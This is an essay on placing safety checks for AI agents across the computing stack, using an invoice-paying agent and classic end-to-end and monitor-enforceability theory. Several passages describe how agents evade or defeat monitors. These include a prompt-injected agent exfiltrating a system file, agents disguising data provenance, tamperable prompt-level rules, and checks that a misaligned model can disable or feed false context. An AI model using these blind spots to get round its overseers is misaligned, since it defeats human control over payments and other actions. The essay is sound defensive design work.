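# Where in the computing stack an AI safety check can work

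## The layers of a deployed AI system and the end-to-end argument

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the hardware and software that run it. Engineers describe this hardware and software in layers. At the bottom, a chip does arithmetic. Firmware, the small programs built into the hardware, starts and configures the machine. An operating system divides the machine's resources among programs, a model server passes text to the model and collects its output, and an agent runtime turns some of that output into actions, such as sending a message or moving money. Each layer's operations are defined in different terms. Chips multiply numbers and operating systems open files, but neither kind of operation is defined in terms of customers or debts.

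A safety check is a mechanism that observes some of these events and can block, change or report them. Designers can place one at any layer, but the harms they want to prevent mostly happen outside the computer. A real-world property is a requirement that refers to effects in the world. For example, "No money goes to a party who is not owed it" is a requirement about suppliers, deliveries and bank accounts. A check can enforce such a property only to the extent that the events at its layer reflect the relevant part of the world.

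Designers of computer networks faced a similar problem when they had to decide which jobs belonged inside the network and which belonged in the computers at its edges. Many of them came to rely on the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) set out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. It holds that some jobs need knowledge that only the application has, so even carefully built lower layers cannot complete them. An invoice is a convenient example.

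### One payment, layer by layer

Suppose a company has an agent pay its invoices, under the rule that money goes only to parties who are owed it. Such agents have begun to appear. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the card network Visa announced a pilot with two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, in which an agent starts and completes invoice payments without a human authenticating them. BILL's agent carries a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details and instructions on what to pay and how. Billtrust verifies the agent before admitting it to a supplier's payment website, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026). That verification establishes who is paying, but not whether the payer owes anything.

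Settling that matter requires many documents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a business agent system with separate functions for reading invoices, spotting duplicates, comparing each invoice with purchase orders and contracts, executing payments, and reconciling the supplier's statements with the company's own records. Sometimes the files don't contain the decision rule. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, includes the task of building a reviewer for supplier invoices and scores the result on 60 of them. The designers don't supply the rule, and they withhold all examples of several kinds of fault, so the builder has to learn the rule by questioning the client.

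The table follows a single payment, to a firm that supplies paper, up through the stack.

| Layer | What a monitor there can record of the payment |
|---|---|
| Chip | Arithmetic: matrix multiplications, memory traffic, running times |
| Firmware | Signed code: evidence that the machine started with approved software |
| Operating system | Network packets: a program reads a file, then opens an encrypted connection to the bank |
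| Model server | A request and a reply, their lengths, and the speed of the reply |
| Agent runtime | A tool call: "pay", with a payee, an account and an amount |
| Output text | A sentence: "I have paid the paper supplier's March invoice" |
| Receiving service | A ledger entry: one balance falls, another rises, with a reference |

Operators collect the readings in the lower rows, mostly to keep the service fast. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model service more finely, into six layers running from the physical machines to the interface that customers call, and describes the measurements available. On the chip, these include memory use and the running time of each kernel, a small program that does one piece of the arithmetic. At the server, they include the delay before the first token (a word or fragment of a word) and the number of tokens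 per second. The model does much the same multiplications, on different numbers, whether it is paying an honest supplier or a fraudster, so all these readings can look normal in both cases.

Such records are hard to interpret even when the fault is in the system itself. Scheinert and colleagues built a model service on eight rented single-GPU machines, deliberately caused faults in it, and tried 24 automated methods of finding the cause. The two methods that traced requests through the system largely failed, and methods that combined several kinds of record did best. The measurements are meant to reveal engineering faults like these, not problems such as an invoice for paper that never arrived.

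Firmware offers another kind of record, which is valuable because it is hard to forge. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for securing agents by the structure of the system around them, points to security chips as anchors of trust that the software above can neither modify nor inspect. These chips can support attestation, a signed statement of which code or configuration is running. Attestation may reveal that someone has replaced the payment agent with a doctored version. But an approved agent produces the same attestation whether it pays a real invoice or a false one.

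The operating system is closer to the agent's actions, because a program must go through it to read a file or reach the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between such low-level events and what the agent is trying to do. For example, when a program writes a file, the system's record looks the same whether the file is a harmless script or a malicious one. The paper's tool, also called AgentSight, combines the text passing between agent and model with the system events that follow it, and has a second model evaluate the combined record. In one trial, an agent assigned to build a software project followed an instruction hidden in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

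The trial shows that a monitor can narrow the gap by using semantic information from a higher layer. But it is a single, easy case, because sending out system files has nothing to do with building software, and the mismatch is visible in the text. The invoice agent's stated goal is to pay an invoice and its action is to pay it, so the combined record contains no mismatch.

The agent runtime is the first layer where the payment is recognizable as a payment. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a runtime, which they call a "harness". The model proposes actions, and the harness controls what the model reads, carries out the actions, stores the state of the task and checks results. *SkVM* (2026) describes an agent that receives a task, then repeatedly reasons, issues a tool call and observes the result until the task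 is done. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

A tool call is a short structured message. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, it consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the location "New York" for a weather tool. For the paper supplier, the name would be something like "pay" and the arguments would be a payee, an account and an amount. A program can check those arguments against a list of approved suppliers or a spending limit, but it could not check matrix multiplications that way. The message doesn't include the purchase order or the delivery note unless someone has arranged for it to.

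The model also writes prose for people to read, such as the sentence in the table, which reports on the payment. That sentence would read just as well whether the payment succeeded, failed, or went to a different account.

The last layer is the service that receives the order. A bank's ledger establishes that money moved, which the model's text cannot do, and test designers have started to measure there. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has models run a simulated online business in which 152 of 576 suppliers operate one of five scams. It scores fraud avoidance by the money that left the bank account and gives no credit for refused offers. This scoring works because the designers decided beforehand which suppliers were frauds. A real company has to find out, and its bank records usually don't show it. Two payments could have identical records even if the ordered paper arrived in only one case. The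 company would find the difference in a delivery note or an empty storeroom.

### Careful file transfer

Saltzer and colleagues worked out their argument using a simpler task, which they called careful file transfer. The goal is to copy a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk over a network without damaging it. The transfer has five steps.

1. On computer A, the file transfer program asks the file system to read the file from disk and receives it in fixed-size blocks.
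2. The program passes the data to A's communication system, which splits it into packets.
3. The network moves the packets to computer B.
4. On B, a communication program unpacks the data and gives it to the other half of the file transfer program.
5. That half asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

The file transfer can fail at several points. The disk at A may return bad data, even if the file was written correctly. Software on either computer may make a mistake while copying the data in memory, and the processor or memory may have a brief fault during the copying. The network may lose packets, change bits or deliver a packet twice. Either computer may crash partway through the transfer.

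One response is to strengthen every step with duplicate copies, time limits, retries and error-detecting codes until each danger is small enough to ignore. But removing the copying mistakes requires writing correct programs, which is difficult, and the author of the file transfer program did not write all the programs involved. Doing everything three times is also wasteful if failures are rare.

Saltzer and colleagues instead favoured a single check at the end. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file, such that an altered file will almost certainly give a different number. The sender stores one with the file. After the transfer, the program on B reads its new copy back from disk, calculates the checksum, and returns the result to A for comparison with the original. If the two match, the transfer counts as complete. If they differ, the program starts again, whatever the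 cause of the error. Two or more failures on the same file suggest that part of the system needs repair.

Suppose the network were perfectly reliable. Packets would no longer be lost or damaged, but the bad disk, the copying mistakes, the memory fault and the crash would all still be possible. The careful application would therefore still need its final checksum and its plan for retrying, and with those it could catch damaged packets even on an unreliable network. A perfect network would make retries less frequent without making the outcome more correct.

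In its general form, the argument is that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with "the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points". A communication system cannot provide such a function by itself, although a partial version inside the network may improve performance. Moors observes in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that even a final checksum gives no absolute guarantee, because a damaged file can by chance produce the expected value. The final check does cover the complete path, and the designer can make its chance of error as small as the application requires.

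An incident at M.I.T. showed how data can be corrupted when programmers leave out the final check. Several local networks there were joined by gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next, and the system verified a checksum on each hop between gateways. Application programmers knew this and assumed the network was reliable, but the checksums didn't protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data from an input buffer to an output buffer. The source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

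Saltzer and colleagues tell this as an anecdote from their own institution and do not say how many files were damaged. The anecdote is useful because it shows how the damage happened. The checks between gateways worked as designed, but the damage occurred in a place they did not cover. Because those checks existed, people also believed they could do without their own.

Another example in the paper is closer to the case of the invoice agent. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, sent a notice back to the sender each time it delivered a message. These notices were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the program at the far end could confirm that. Similarly, a runtime's log of a successful call to a payment tool may show only that the bank's computer received an order, not whether the supplier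 has the money or was owed it.

Duplicates raise a similar difficulty. A network can discard the extra copy when it accidentally duplicates a packet. But if the agent receives no reply from the bank and sends its order again, the network treats the two orders as separate, legitimate messages and delivers both. Only a program that recognizes that both orders are for the same invoice can suppress the second, and that program can also handle the network's own duplicates.

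The paper uses banks as an example. Bank audits find high-level mistakes, such as a withdrawal from the wrong account, and also catch low-level database errors. Since a bank has to run audits anyway, Saltzer and colleagues infer that it may do better with a cheap method that makes database errors very rare than with an expensive one that eliminates them.

### What lower layers can add, and where the ends are

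The lower layers are still useful, and Saltzer and colleagues warn against concluding otherwise. They consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If the only safeguard is a check on the finished file, the chance that a file of *n* packets arrives whole is 0.99 to the power *n*. A file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37% of the time, so it needs about three attempts on average, while a file of 1,000 packets needs some 23,000. Having a lower layer resend each lost packet makes the larger transfer practical.

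The early checks do not have to be perfect, because the final one remains. How much effort to put into them is an engineering trade-off, and more effort is not always worthwhile. A check in a lower layer adds overhead for every application that shares the layer, including those that don't need the check, and the layer may have too little information to do the check efficiently. The argument also doesn't determine where an early check should go. The file transfer program could itself verify the file in portions as they arrive. About twenty years later, Moors examined the same trade-off and found that repairing errors close to where they occur saves time and network capacity, but that repeating the work at every hop adds delay. Moors declined to draw a general rule. For the invoice agent, a runtime that rejects malformed account numbers prevents some failed payments, but the accounts department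 still has to establish that the company owes the money.

The other qualification is that the ends are easy to misidentify. Saltzer and colleagues compare two uses of a network that carries speech. In a live conversation, the network should pass on flawed sound, or silence, because waiting to repair every damaged packet would disrupt the talk, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat what was lost. Someone listening to a recorded message cannot ask, and a short delay before the message is stored does no harm, so accuracy in the lower layers is worth having. The packets could be identical in both cases, but the ends differ in who or what they are and in what they can do about an error. For this reason, Saltzer and colleagues call their argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline".

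Moors puts the ends at the points where information originates and where someone or something finally uses it, which in a telephone call means the people and not the telephones. He points out that TCP, the software in each computer that resends lost packets, only runs on the same machine as the endpoint of a file transfer, though many engineers treat it as the endpoint itself. Its checks finish before the data reaches the disk. Most applications nevertheless rely on TCP and do no checking of their own. Programmers decide to trust the machine because reading every file back from disk is slow and errors inside a single computer are rare. Moors thinks this decision is often reasonable, but he insists that it rests on trust and not on the end-to-end argument.

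In the invoice case, the end is normally the company's accounts department. The purpose of the arrangement is to settle the company's debts, and only someone who can compare the payment with the order, the delivery and the record of earlier payments can judge whether it has succeeded. If the terms of the deal exist only in a manager's memory, the manager is the end. The agent runtime is easy to mistake for the end, as TCP is, because it is the last software on the company's side before the money moves and it handles something recognisable as a payment. The bank is easy to mistake for the end too, because the money moves there.

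People want AI systems to respect real-world properties, but the chip, firmware, operating system, runtime and output text each expose only part of what such a property depends on. If the end-to-end argument applies to AI unchanged, a complete check has to sit at the endpoint, and checks lower down are worth having because they make failures rarer or easier to correct. But the argument also assumes that the endpoint can perform the check, and Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, doubt that an AI agent can. They treat the agent as the endpoint for controlling what data leaves it, but put the control outside the agent because attackers can manipulate it. An analysis of each layer has to settle which part of a real-world property a check can establish from the events available there, and who or what can make the remaining comparison.

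## Where AI oversight departs from the file-transfer case

In careful file transfer, both computers are meant to deliver the file intact, a short calculation shows whether the copy is good, and replacing a bad copy takes only the time to send another. An agent that pays invoices may lack all three advantages. When it does, the advice to put the complete check at the endpoint needs to change.

### Three assumptions behind the final checksum

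Saltzer and colleagues say that the network is unreliable, but they also assume, without saying so, that the two computers are honest. Clark, one of those colleagues, later exposed this assumption with Blumenthal in *The end-to-end argument and application design*. Their example adds a person in St. Louis who wants a file copied from San Francisco to Boston. She asks each computer for the checksum of its copy and compares the two. If the Boston computer deliberately corrupts the file, it can still report the checksum of the correct version, and she may never find out. Clark and Blumenthal conclude that any careful procedure depends on some components being trustworthy.

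In an AI agent, the model does the work at the endpoint, and the check often has to guard against the model itself. The model may have misunderstood the task, or training may have given it aims that its developers didn't want. An attacker may also have planted instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). If the company asks the agent whether an invoice was genuine, it is relying on the same model that it needs to check.

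Tran and colleagues keep their control on outgoing data outside the agent because the agent would otherwise be policing itself. They regard an outside control as an application of the end-to-end argument, since the argument's test is whether the endpoint can do the whole job. But they overstate the case by claiming that their control leaves nothing to complete elsewhere. They acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies to the control. The control also cannot follow data into outside services.

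File transfer also relies on the program being able to try again. Retrying turns a chance of failure into a delay, because the file eventually arrives. But if an agent pays a fraudster who then empties the account, trying again doesn't recover the money. Suppose each payment an agent makes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an unrecoverable loss. Over 1,000 independent payments, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. An audit may find the loss, but it can't reverse it. To prevent irreversible harm, the check has to happen before the payment takes effect, when some of the evidence may not exist yet.

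A monitor can gain time by delaying an action's effect. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that applies file changes to a copy only the agent sees. It can also hold an outgoing message while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. The agent's later behaviour may then reveal the purpose of an earlier step that looked innocent. If the agent needs the real answer to a request, such as fetching a web page, the monitor must decide immediately. A short delay also doesn't help when the evidence lies outside the computer, since holding a payment for ten minutes won't reveal whether the paper it pays for will arrive.

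The remaining assumption is that a quick, exact test of success exists. A program can calculate a checksum without interpreting the file, because success just means that the copy equals the original. The rule that money goes only to parties who are owed it has no original to compare against. The nearest substitute is matching the invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, which fails if the delivery note is forged. For other harms, such as bad medical advice, there are even fewer records to check against.

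Hempel and colleagues face this difficulty in their own design. People who set tasks can rarely specify their intent completely in advance, so the monitor refers doubtful effects to a "decision oracle", a language model or a human. Hempel and colleagues trust the oracle to be benign but not to be correct, because nobody can generally validate its decisions. A designer can make a checksum's chance of error as small as necessary, but nobody knows how to do that for a judge of intentions.

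Some AI tasks resemble file transfer. If an agent rewrites a program and the new version must produce the same output as the old one, a machine can compare the outputs and an engineer can throw away a bad version. As long as the agent can't alter the comparison, the 1984 advice applies almost unchanged.

### From end-to-end to trust-to-trust

Clark and Blumenthal propose choosing where to put a function by trust instead of location. Under their "trust-to-trust argument", the function belongs with the application "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job", which may be the user's own machine or a server that somebody else runs. The principals, the people or organizations whose purposes the application serves, decide which points qualify. A server can be reliable and still not qualify, because its operator's interests may conflict with the user's.

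Many virus filters run on mail servers in the middle of the path, even though this seems to violate the end-to-end argument. Clark and Blumenthal think this is often the better place for them, because a virus might attack the user's computer before a checker there could detect it. Untrusted text can likewise corrupt a language model that reads it, so the model is a poor place to inspect that text.

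Trust also depends on the job. Clark and Blumenthal note that someone may trust a router to forward packets but not to keep them secret. Similarly, a company could trust an agent to read invoices without trusting it to approve them.

Principals cannot always choose which services they rely on. Clark and Blumenthal retell the story of a volunteer in Africa whose only available mail server kept losing messages. The users rebuilt an end-to-end check among themselves, the only parties they trusted, by numbering their messages in the subject line and confirming the numbers by return mail.

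### Whose end it is

Different principals can disagree about what the system is for. Clark and Blumenthal write that "one actor's end is another actor's middle", and give music sharing as one example. Two people exchanging a song see their computers as the ends, while the copyright holder sees the same computers as places to intervene. The copyright holder has pressed manufacturers to build "trusted systems" (Clark and Blumenthal ask "trusted by whom?") that stop owners from doing certain things with the data.

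An invoice agent has at least four kinds of principal or affected party, and each has reason to want the check somewhere different.

| Party | What success means to them | Where a check would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| User: the employee who sets the task | The agent does as asked | On the employee's screen, as a request for approval |
| Operator: the company that runs the agent | Payments follow company policy | In a payment system that the employee cannot reconfigure |
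| Third party: a supplier, or someone whose account a fraudster is using | They receive what they are owed and lose nothing | At the bank, or another service outside the company |
| The public | Nobody uses the system for fraud or money laundering | Where neither the employee nor the company can remove it |

Suppose the employee tells the agent to pay a friend's firm for work the firm never did. The agent obeys, and the user's end reports complete success. An approval prompt wouldn't help, because the employee would approve the payment. The company needs a mandatory control, which the user cannot turn off, rather than a discretionary one, which leaves the decision to the user. Clark and Blumenthal trace mandatory controls to the handling of classified information, where administrators took access decisions away from the individual at the computer. Such a control isn't necessarily hostile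 to the user. Some employees are comfortable with their employer's systems and others fear surveillance, but neither group can change the arrangement.

Whether a control is mandatory depends on whom it is meant to constrain. A spending limit binds the employee, but the company can raise it whenever it likes. If the company is laundering money, the limit offers no protection, and the check has to move to the bank or beyond. Hempel and colleagues mostly assume that the person who sets the task is also the operator who writes the policy. Their analysis would have to separate the two roles to cover a dishonest employee.

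The end-to-end argument offers little help in choosing between these parties. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001), Blumenthal and Clark pointed out that it gives no obvious way to reason about an outsider who demands a place in an exchange between willing ends. Their example is a government trying to wiretap "dissidents". Most people raised with free speech side with the dissidents, but many become less sure if the targets are called "terrorists", although the wiretap is the same. An engineer can determine who is able to switch off a check in a given place, but who ought to be able to is a political question. Blumenthal and Clark prefer to leave trust decisions with the user, which is hard to defend when the danger comes from the user.

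### Checks that the endpoint cannot switch off

Saltzer and colleagues make an exception for misbehaving endpoints in their 1984 paper. They argue that applications should encrypt their own messages, since they can then manage their own keys and the data is never exposed outside the application. But they allow that the network may also encrypt all traffic automatically, to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending information unencrypted. This encryption can be crude, with a single key shared by all machines. They consider the two uses complementary because neither serves the other's purpose.

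The exception works because it requires only that nothing cross the network in readable form, and the network can ensure this by encrypting every message without interpreting it. Encryption does not check whether a program should have sent the message, and a program could still pass a secret to another machine that holds the shared key.

Moors describes a similar practice in military systems, where buyers want fast commercial computers but can't prove that these will keep secrets. They encrypt the link so that they don't have to trust the computers. He concludes that the right place for a function depends on who is responsible for it and whom that party can trust.

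A check on an untrusted program needs protection from that program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the standard requirements in a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report assumed that a malicious user might have legitimate access and be able to run any program. Its answer was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

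1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its decisions are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes it becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson tested a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this restriction while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so the memory check was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Attackers had also broken into the system in several authorized exercises.

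*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same requirements to AI agents and finds that rules written into a model's prompt meet none of them. The model receives the rules, the user's request and any untrusted text as one input, and it cannot tell them apart. In experiments on three coding agents, some access checks covered only individual tools, so one tool's refusal did not apply to the whole agent. In addition, a model monitoring permissions received text that the agent controlled. The experiments tested whether boundaries held and did not measure how often real attacks would succeed.

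Even a perfect reference monitor leaves many risks uncovered. Anderson assumes that the system has identified its users correctly and that the hardware works. The monitor also checks only whether an action is permitted, not what purpose it serves, so an agent with permission to pay suppliers can pay a fraudulent one without exceeding its authority. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate powers to serve someone else's ends.

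### Tamper resistance against meaning

The difficulty of placing an AI safety check can be written as an argument:

1. A check guards against a model only if the model cannot disable it, avoid it or control the information it relies on.
2. A check can separate harmful actions from harmless ones only if it has the information that distinguishes them.
3. The lower a check sits in the computing stack, the harder it is for the model to tamper with.
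4. The higher it sits, the more of the distinguishing information it has.
5. So a check at any single layer gives up some tamper resistance or some understanding.

Premise 1 applies to any model that works against its check, whether for its own aims or an attacker's. A check that the model could evade is still useful against honest mistakes. Premise 2 is also general, but it applies only to checks that must let good actions through. For example, a company that blocks every payment needs no information to avoid paying fraudsters.

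Whether premise 3 holds depends on the design. Lower layers usually control what runs above them. For example, an operating system can stop any program. That advantage disappears if the agent has administrator rights over the operating system. A check high in the stack can also be out of the agent's reach. The bank's fraud department works at the level of payments, and the agent has no more power over it than any other customer. Separation from the model protects a check, and low placement often provides that separation but does not guarantee it.

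Premise 4 depends on the design too. A terminal command is a high-level action, but its effects may be far from obvious. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work through a terminal, criticizes earlier monitors for assuming that every action is a structured call with a known meaning and an explicit target. The monitor's designers verify its policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compile the policy directly into the monitor. The proof can show that the monitor follows its policy, but not that the policy's assumptions about the world are correct.

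Designers can also give a protected check information about what an action means. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a monitor that grants temporary authorization for one exact financial action, under the current mandate and policy, and ties it to evidence collected afterwards. How much this helps depends on who supplies the information. The agent cannot falsify a list of debts that comes from the accounts department, but a monitor that relies on the agent's own list still depends on the agent being trustworthy.

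*Parallax* goes further and argues that no language-level mechanism can make an agent safe. According to the paper, training and output filters improve a model's judgements but don't constrain its actions, so safety needs structural rules that hold whatever state the model is in. This answers premise 1 well but doesn't address premise 2, because a rule that always holds can still permit the wrong payment.

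Hempel and colleagues measured how much their monitor depends on an oracle, a judge that can interpret the agent's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed about 85% of its ordinary tasks, much the same as without the monitor. They then had the monitor refuse everything the written policy didn't allow, without consulting the oracle. Attacks succeeded about as often as with the oracle, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks, about half as many.

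These results assume an agent that follows planted instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from. If the agent does disguise it, Hempel and colleagues guarantee only what they call confinement, which means that every effect has to pass the monitor and none becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it. Even with confinement, the monitor may release an effect it should have blocked.

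## Which properties a check can enforce from what it sees

A monitor that every effect must pass through still has to decide which effects to release using only the events it has observed. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved theorems about which requirements such a monitor can enforce. These theorems hold at every layer because their proofs do not depend on whether an event is a memory access or a bank transfer.

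### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the basic theorem for monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls, and most protections in operating systems and hardware work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead examine the program's text, so they can draw conclusions about every run the program might have.

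Schneider represents an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. For the invoice agent, one execution might be "read the invoice, look up the supplier, pay". He represents a program as the set of all executions it could produce, and a security policy as a predicate on such sets, meaning a test that a whole set passes or fails. He keeps the definition of a policy broad because a narrower one might have excluded the awkward policies from the start and made the theorem trivial.

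The proof narrows down the policies that a halting monitor can enforce:

1. **One execution at a time.** The monitor observes the execution that is happening and not the others that the program might have produced. The policy must therefore come down to a test that each execution passes or fails by itself.
2. **No knowledge of the future.** If the steps so far fail the test, the monitor has to stop the program, even if later steps would have put matters right, because the program might end before taking them. So once an execution fails, every continuation of it must fail too.
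3. **A definite moment to act.** The monitor can only reject an execution after some finite number of steps, so every failing execution must already fail by then.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. The term comes from program verification and is much narrower than "AI safety". A policy is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider concludes that no halting monitor can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

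Access control is a safety property. If the agent is forbidden to open the payroll file, every violation ends in an attempt to open it, and the monitor can stop the program there.

Information flow concerns what an outsider can infer about a secret, and it cannot be tested by looking at a single execution. Suppose a program sends the word "yes" to an outside server. Whether the message reveals the secret depends on whether the program would have sent "yes" if the secret had been different, which the one execution does not show.

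The availability rule that nobody is denied a resource forever is not a safety property, because at any moment the user may still get access later. A rule that nobody waits longer than 60 seconds is a safety property, because a 61-second wait breaks it whatever happens afterward. But a monitor still cannot enforce this rule, because the clock keeps running after the monitor stops the program. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

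Schneider also discusses a sale in which the customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Likewise, in the paper supplier example, "the company does not pay before the paper arrives" is a safety property, but "the supplier eventually delivers what the company has paid for" is not.

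Schneider describes a monitor as an automaton, a machine that changes state as events arrive. His example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", in which the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to the state "file read", in which every step except sending is allowed. The automaton has no transition for a send in this state, so if the program attempts one, the monitor halts it. No transition leads back to "no file read", so the program can never send again.

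This monitor needs to remember only one fact about the past. Defining "send" is the difficult part. Schneider points out that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and the rule works only if the designer has found them all. For example, an agent without access to email might still be able to send a message by writing a note in a shared calendar.

### Monitors that hold actions back

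Halting the program is a crude response to a violation. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. They model these monitors as "edit automata". They require that any monitor's output always obey the policy, and that the monitor not change the meaning of executions that already obey it.

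Suppose an agent must record every payment in an audit log, either before or after making it. If the agent pays first, the execution breaks the rule until the entry appears. A halting monitor would have to stop the agent at the payment, even if the agent was about to write the entry. An edit automaton can withhold the payment, let the agent continue as if it had gone through, and release both actions once the agent writes the entry. Databases handle unfinished transactions similarly, as does the monitor by Hempel and colleagues that applies a coding agent's file changes to a copy.

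Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce rules called renewal properties, provided that a computer can decide whether each finite execution obeys the rule and that doing nothing obeys it. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The automaton withholds actions until the execution reaches a valid point, then releases them. If the execution keeps reaching valid points, every action is eventually released. Otherwise, the output ends at the last valid point.

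All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is any rule that an execution must consist of complete transactions. The rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens is not a renewal property if the program can open at least two things. The program could always open one before closing the other. It would eventually close each of them, but something would always be open, so the monitor could never release the actions.

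The technique requires the monitor to imitate the effects of the actions it withholds, which is often impossible when those actions involve an outside system. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email to which the program needs a reply. The monitor has to send the email to get the reply, so it can't wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the email. It also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

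### Actions a monitor cannot prevent

Schneider's deadline example shows that some safety properties are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains which ones by dividing actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe clock ticks, and in most subsystems it can only observe an administrator's changes to users' permissions.

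Basin and colleagues compare two rules. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or control the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed, so the rule is enforceable. The second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. This rule is unenforceable because the violation happens on a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent. Both rules are safety properties, so Schneider's condition doesn't distinguish them. Basin and colleagues replace it with a stronger condition, which requires every violation to become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. With some further conditions about computability, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for enforcement.

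Which actions a monitor can prevent depends on where in the stack it runs. An agent runtime can refuse a call to the payment tool, but it can only observe a supplier's email arriving. Once the bank has accepted the order, the runtime can record the payment but can't prevent it. The runtime therefore can't enforce a rule about what happens to the money afterwards, however complete its records are.

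Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor observes every action, which no layer of an AI system does. Control engineers had already studied hidden events in supervisory control, the theory of controllers for systems that move in discrete steps, such as production lines. In 1988 Lin and Wonham proved when a controller with a partial view can hold a system to exactly a desired set of behaviours. Apart from a technical condition on which behaviours count as complete, two requirements are necessary and sufficient:

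- **Controllability:** no event that the controller is unable to prevent takes the system outside the desired set.
- **Observability:** if two acceptable histories produce the same observations, the rule never allows an event after one of them and forbids it after the other, where both are possible.

Observability is necessary because the controller's decision depends only on its observations, so two histories that look alike must get the same decision. Suppose the paper reached the warehouse in one history and never left the supplier in the other. If the runtime has the same purchase order and invoice in both cases, it must either pay both times or refuse both times, and one of those decisions is wrong. Choosing at random only spreads the mistakes over both histories. A more capable model in the monitor doesn't help either, unless it has another source of information about the delivery.

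### Ten thousand payments

The observability condition determines whether perfect enforcement is possible, but not how many mistakes a check must make when it isn't. In an invented example, a company's agent prepares 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong because the company doesn't owe the payee the money. Two of the wrong payments are among the 9,000 to payees on an approved list, and the other 18 are among the 1,000 to new payees. The ledger in the table is the company's record of its debts, assumed to be complete and correct.

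| Information available to the check | Decision | Wrong payments made | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes payments | Pay everyone | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing that distinguishes payments | Pay no one | 0 | 9,980 |
| The approved list | Pay only approved payees | 2 | 982 |
| The ledger of debts | Pay only what the ledger shows | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows apply to a check on the chip's arithmetic. Such a check could also block payments at random, but to stop 18 of the 20 wrong payments on average, it would have to block 90% of all payments, including about 8,982 good ones. The approved list also stops 18 wrong payments but blocks only 982 good ones.

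The smallest possible error follows from the same reasoning as the observability condition. All payments that produce the same observation *o* get the same decision, so the check is wrong about either the good ones or the bad ones in that group. It does best by choosing the smaller group each time:

minimum error = Σ<sub>o</sub> min{P(good, o), P(bad, o)}

Here P(good, o) is the probability that a payment is good and produces the observation *o*. A check that can't distinguish payments has a minimum error of min{0.998, 0.002}, or 0.2%. With the approved list, the minimum is min{0.8998, 0.0002} + min{0.0982, 0.0018}, which is still 0.2%, because good payments far outnumber bad ones even among new payees. If every mistake counted equally, the company should pay everyone. With the ledger, the minimum error is zero.

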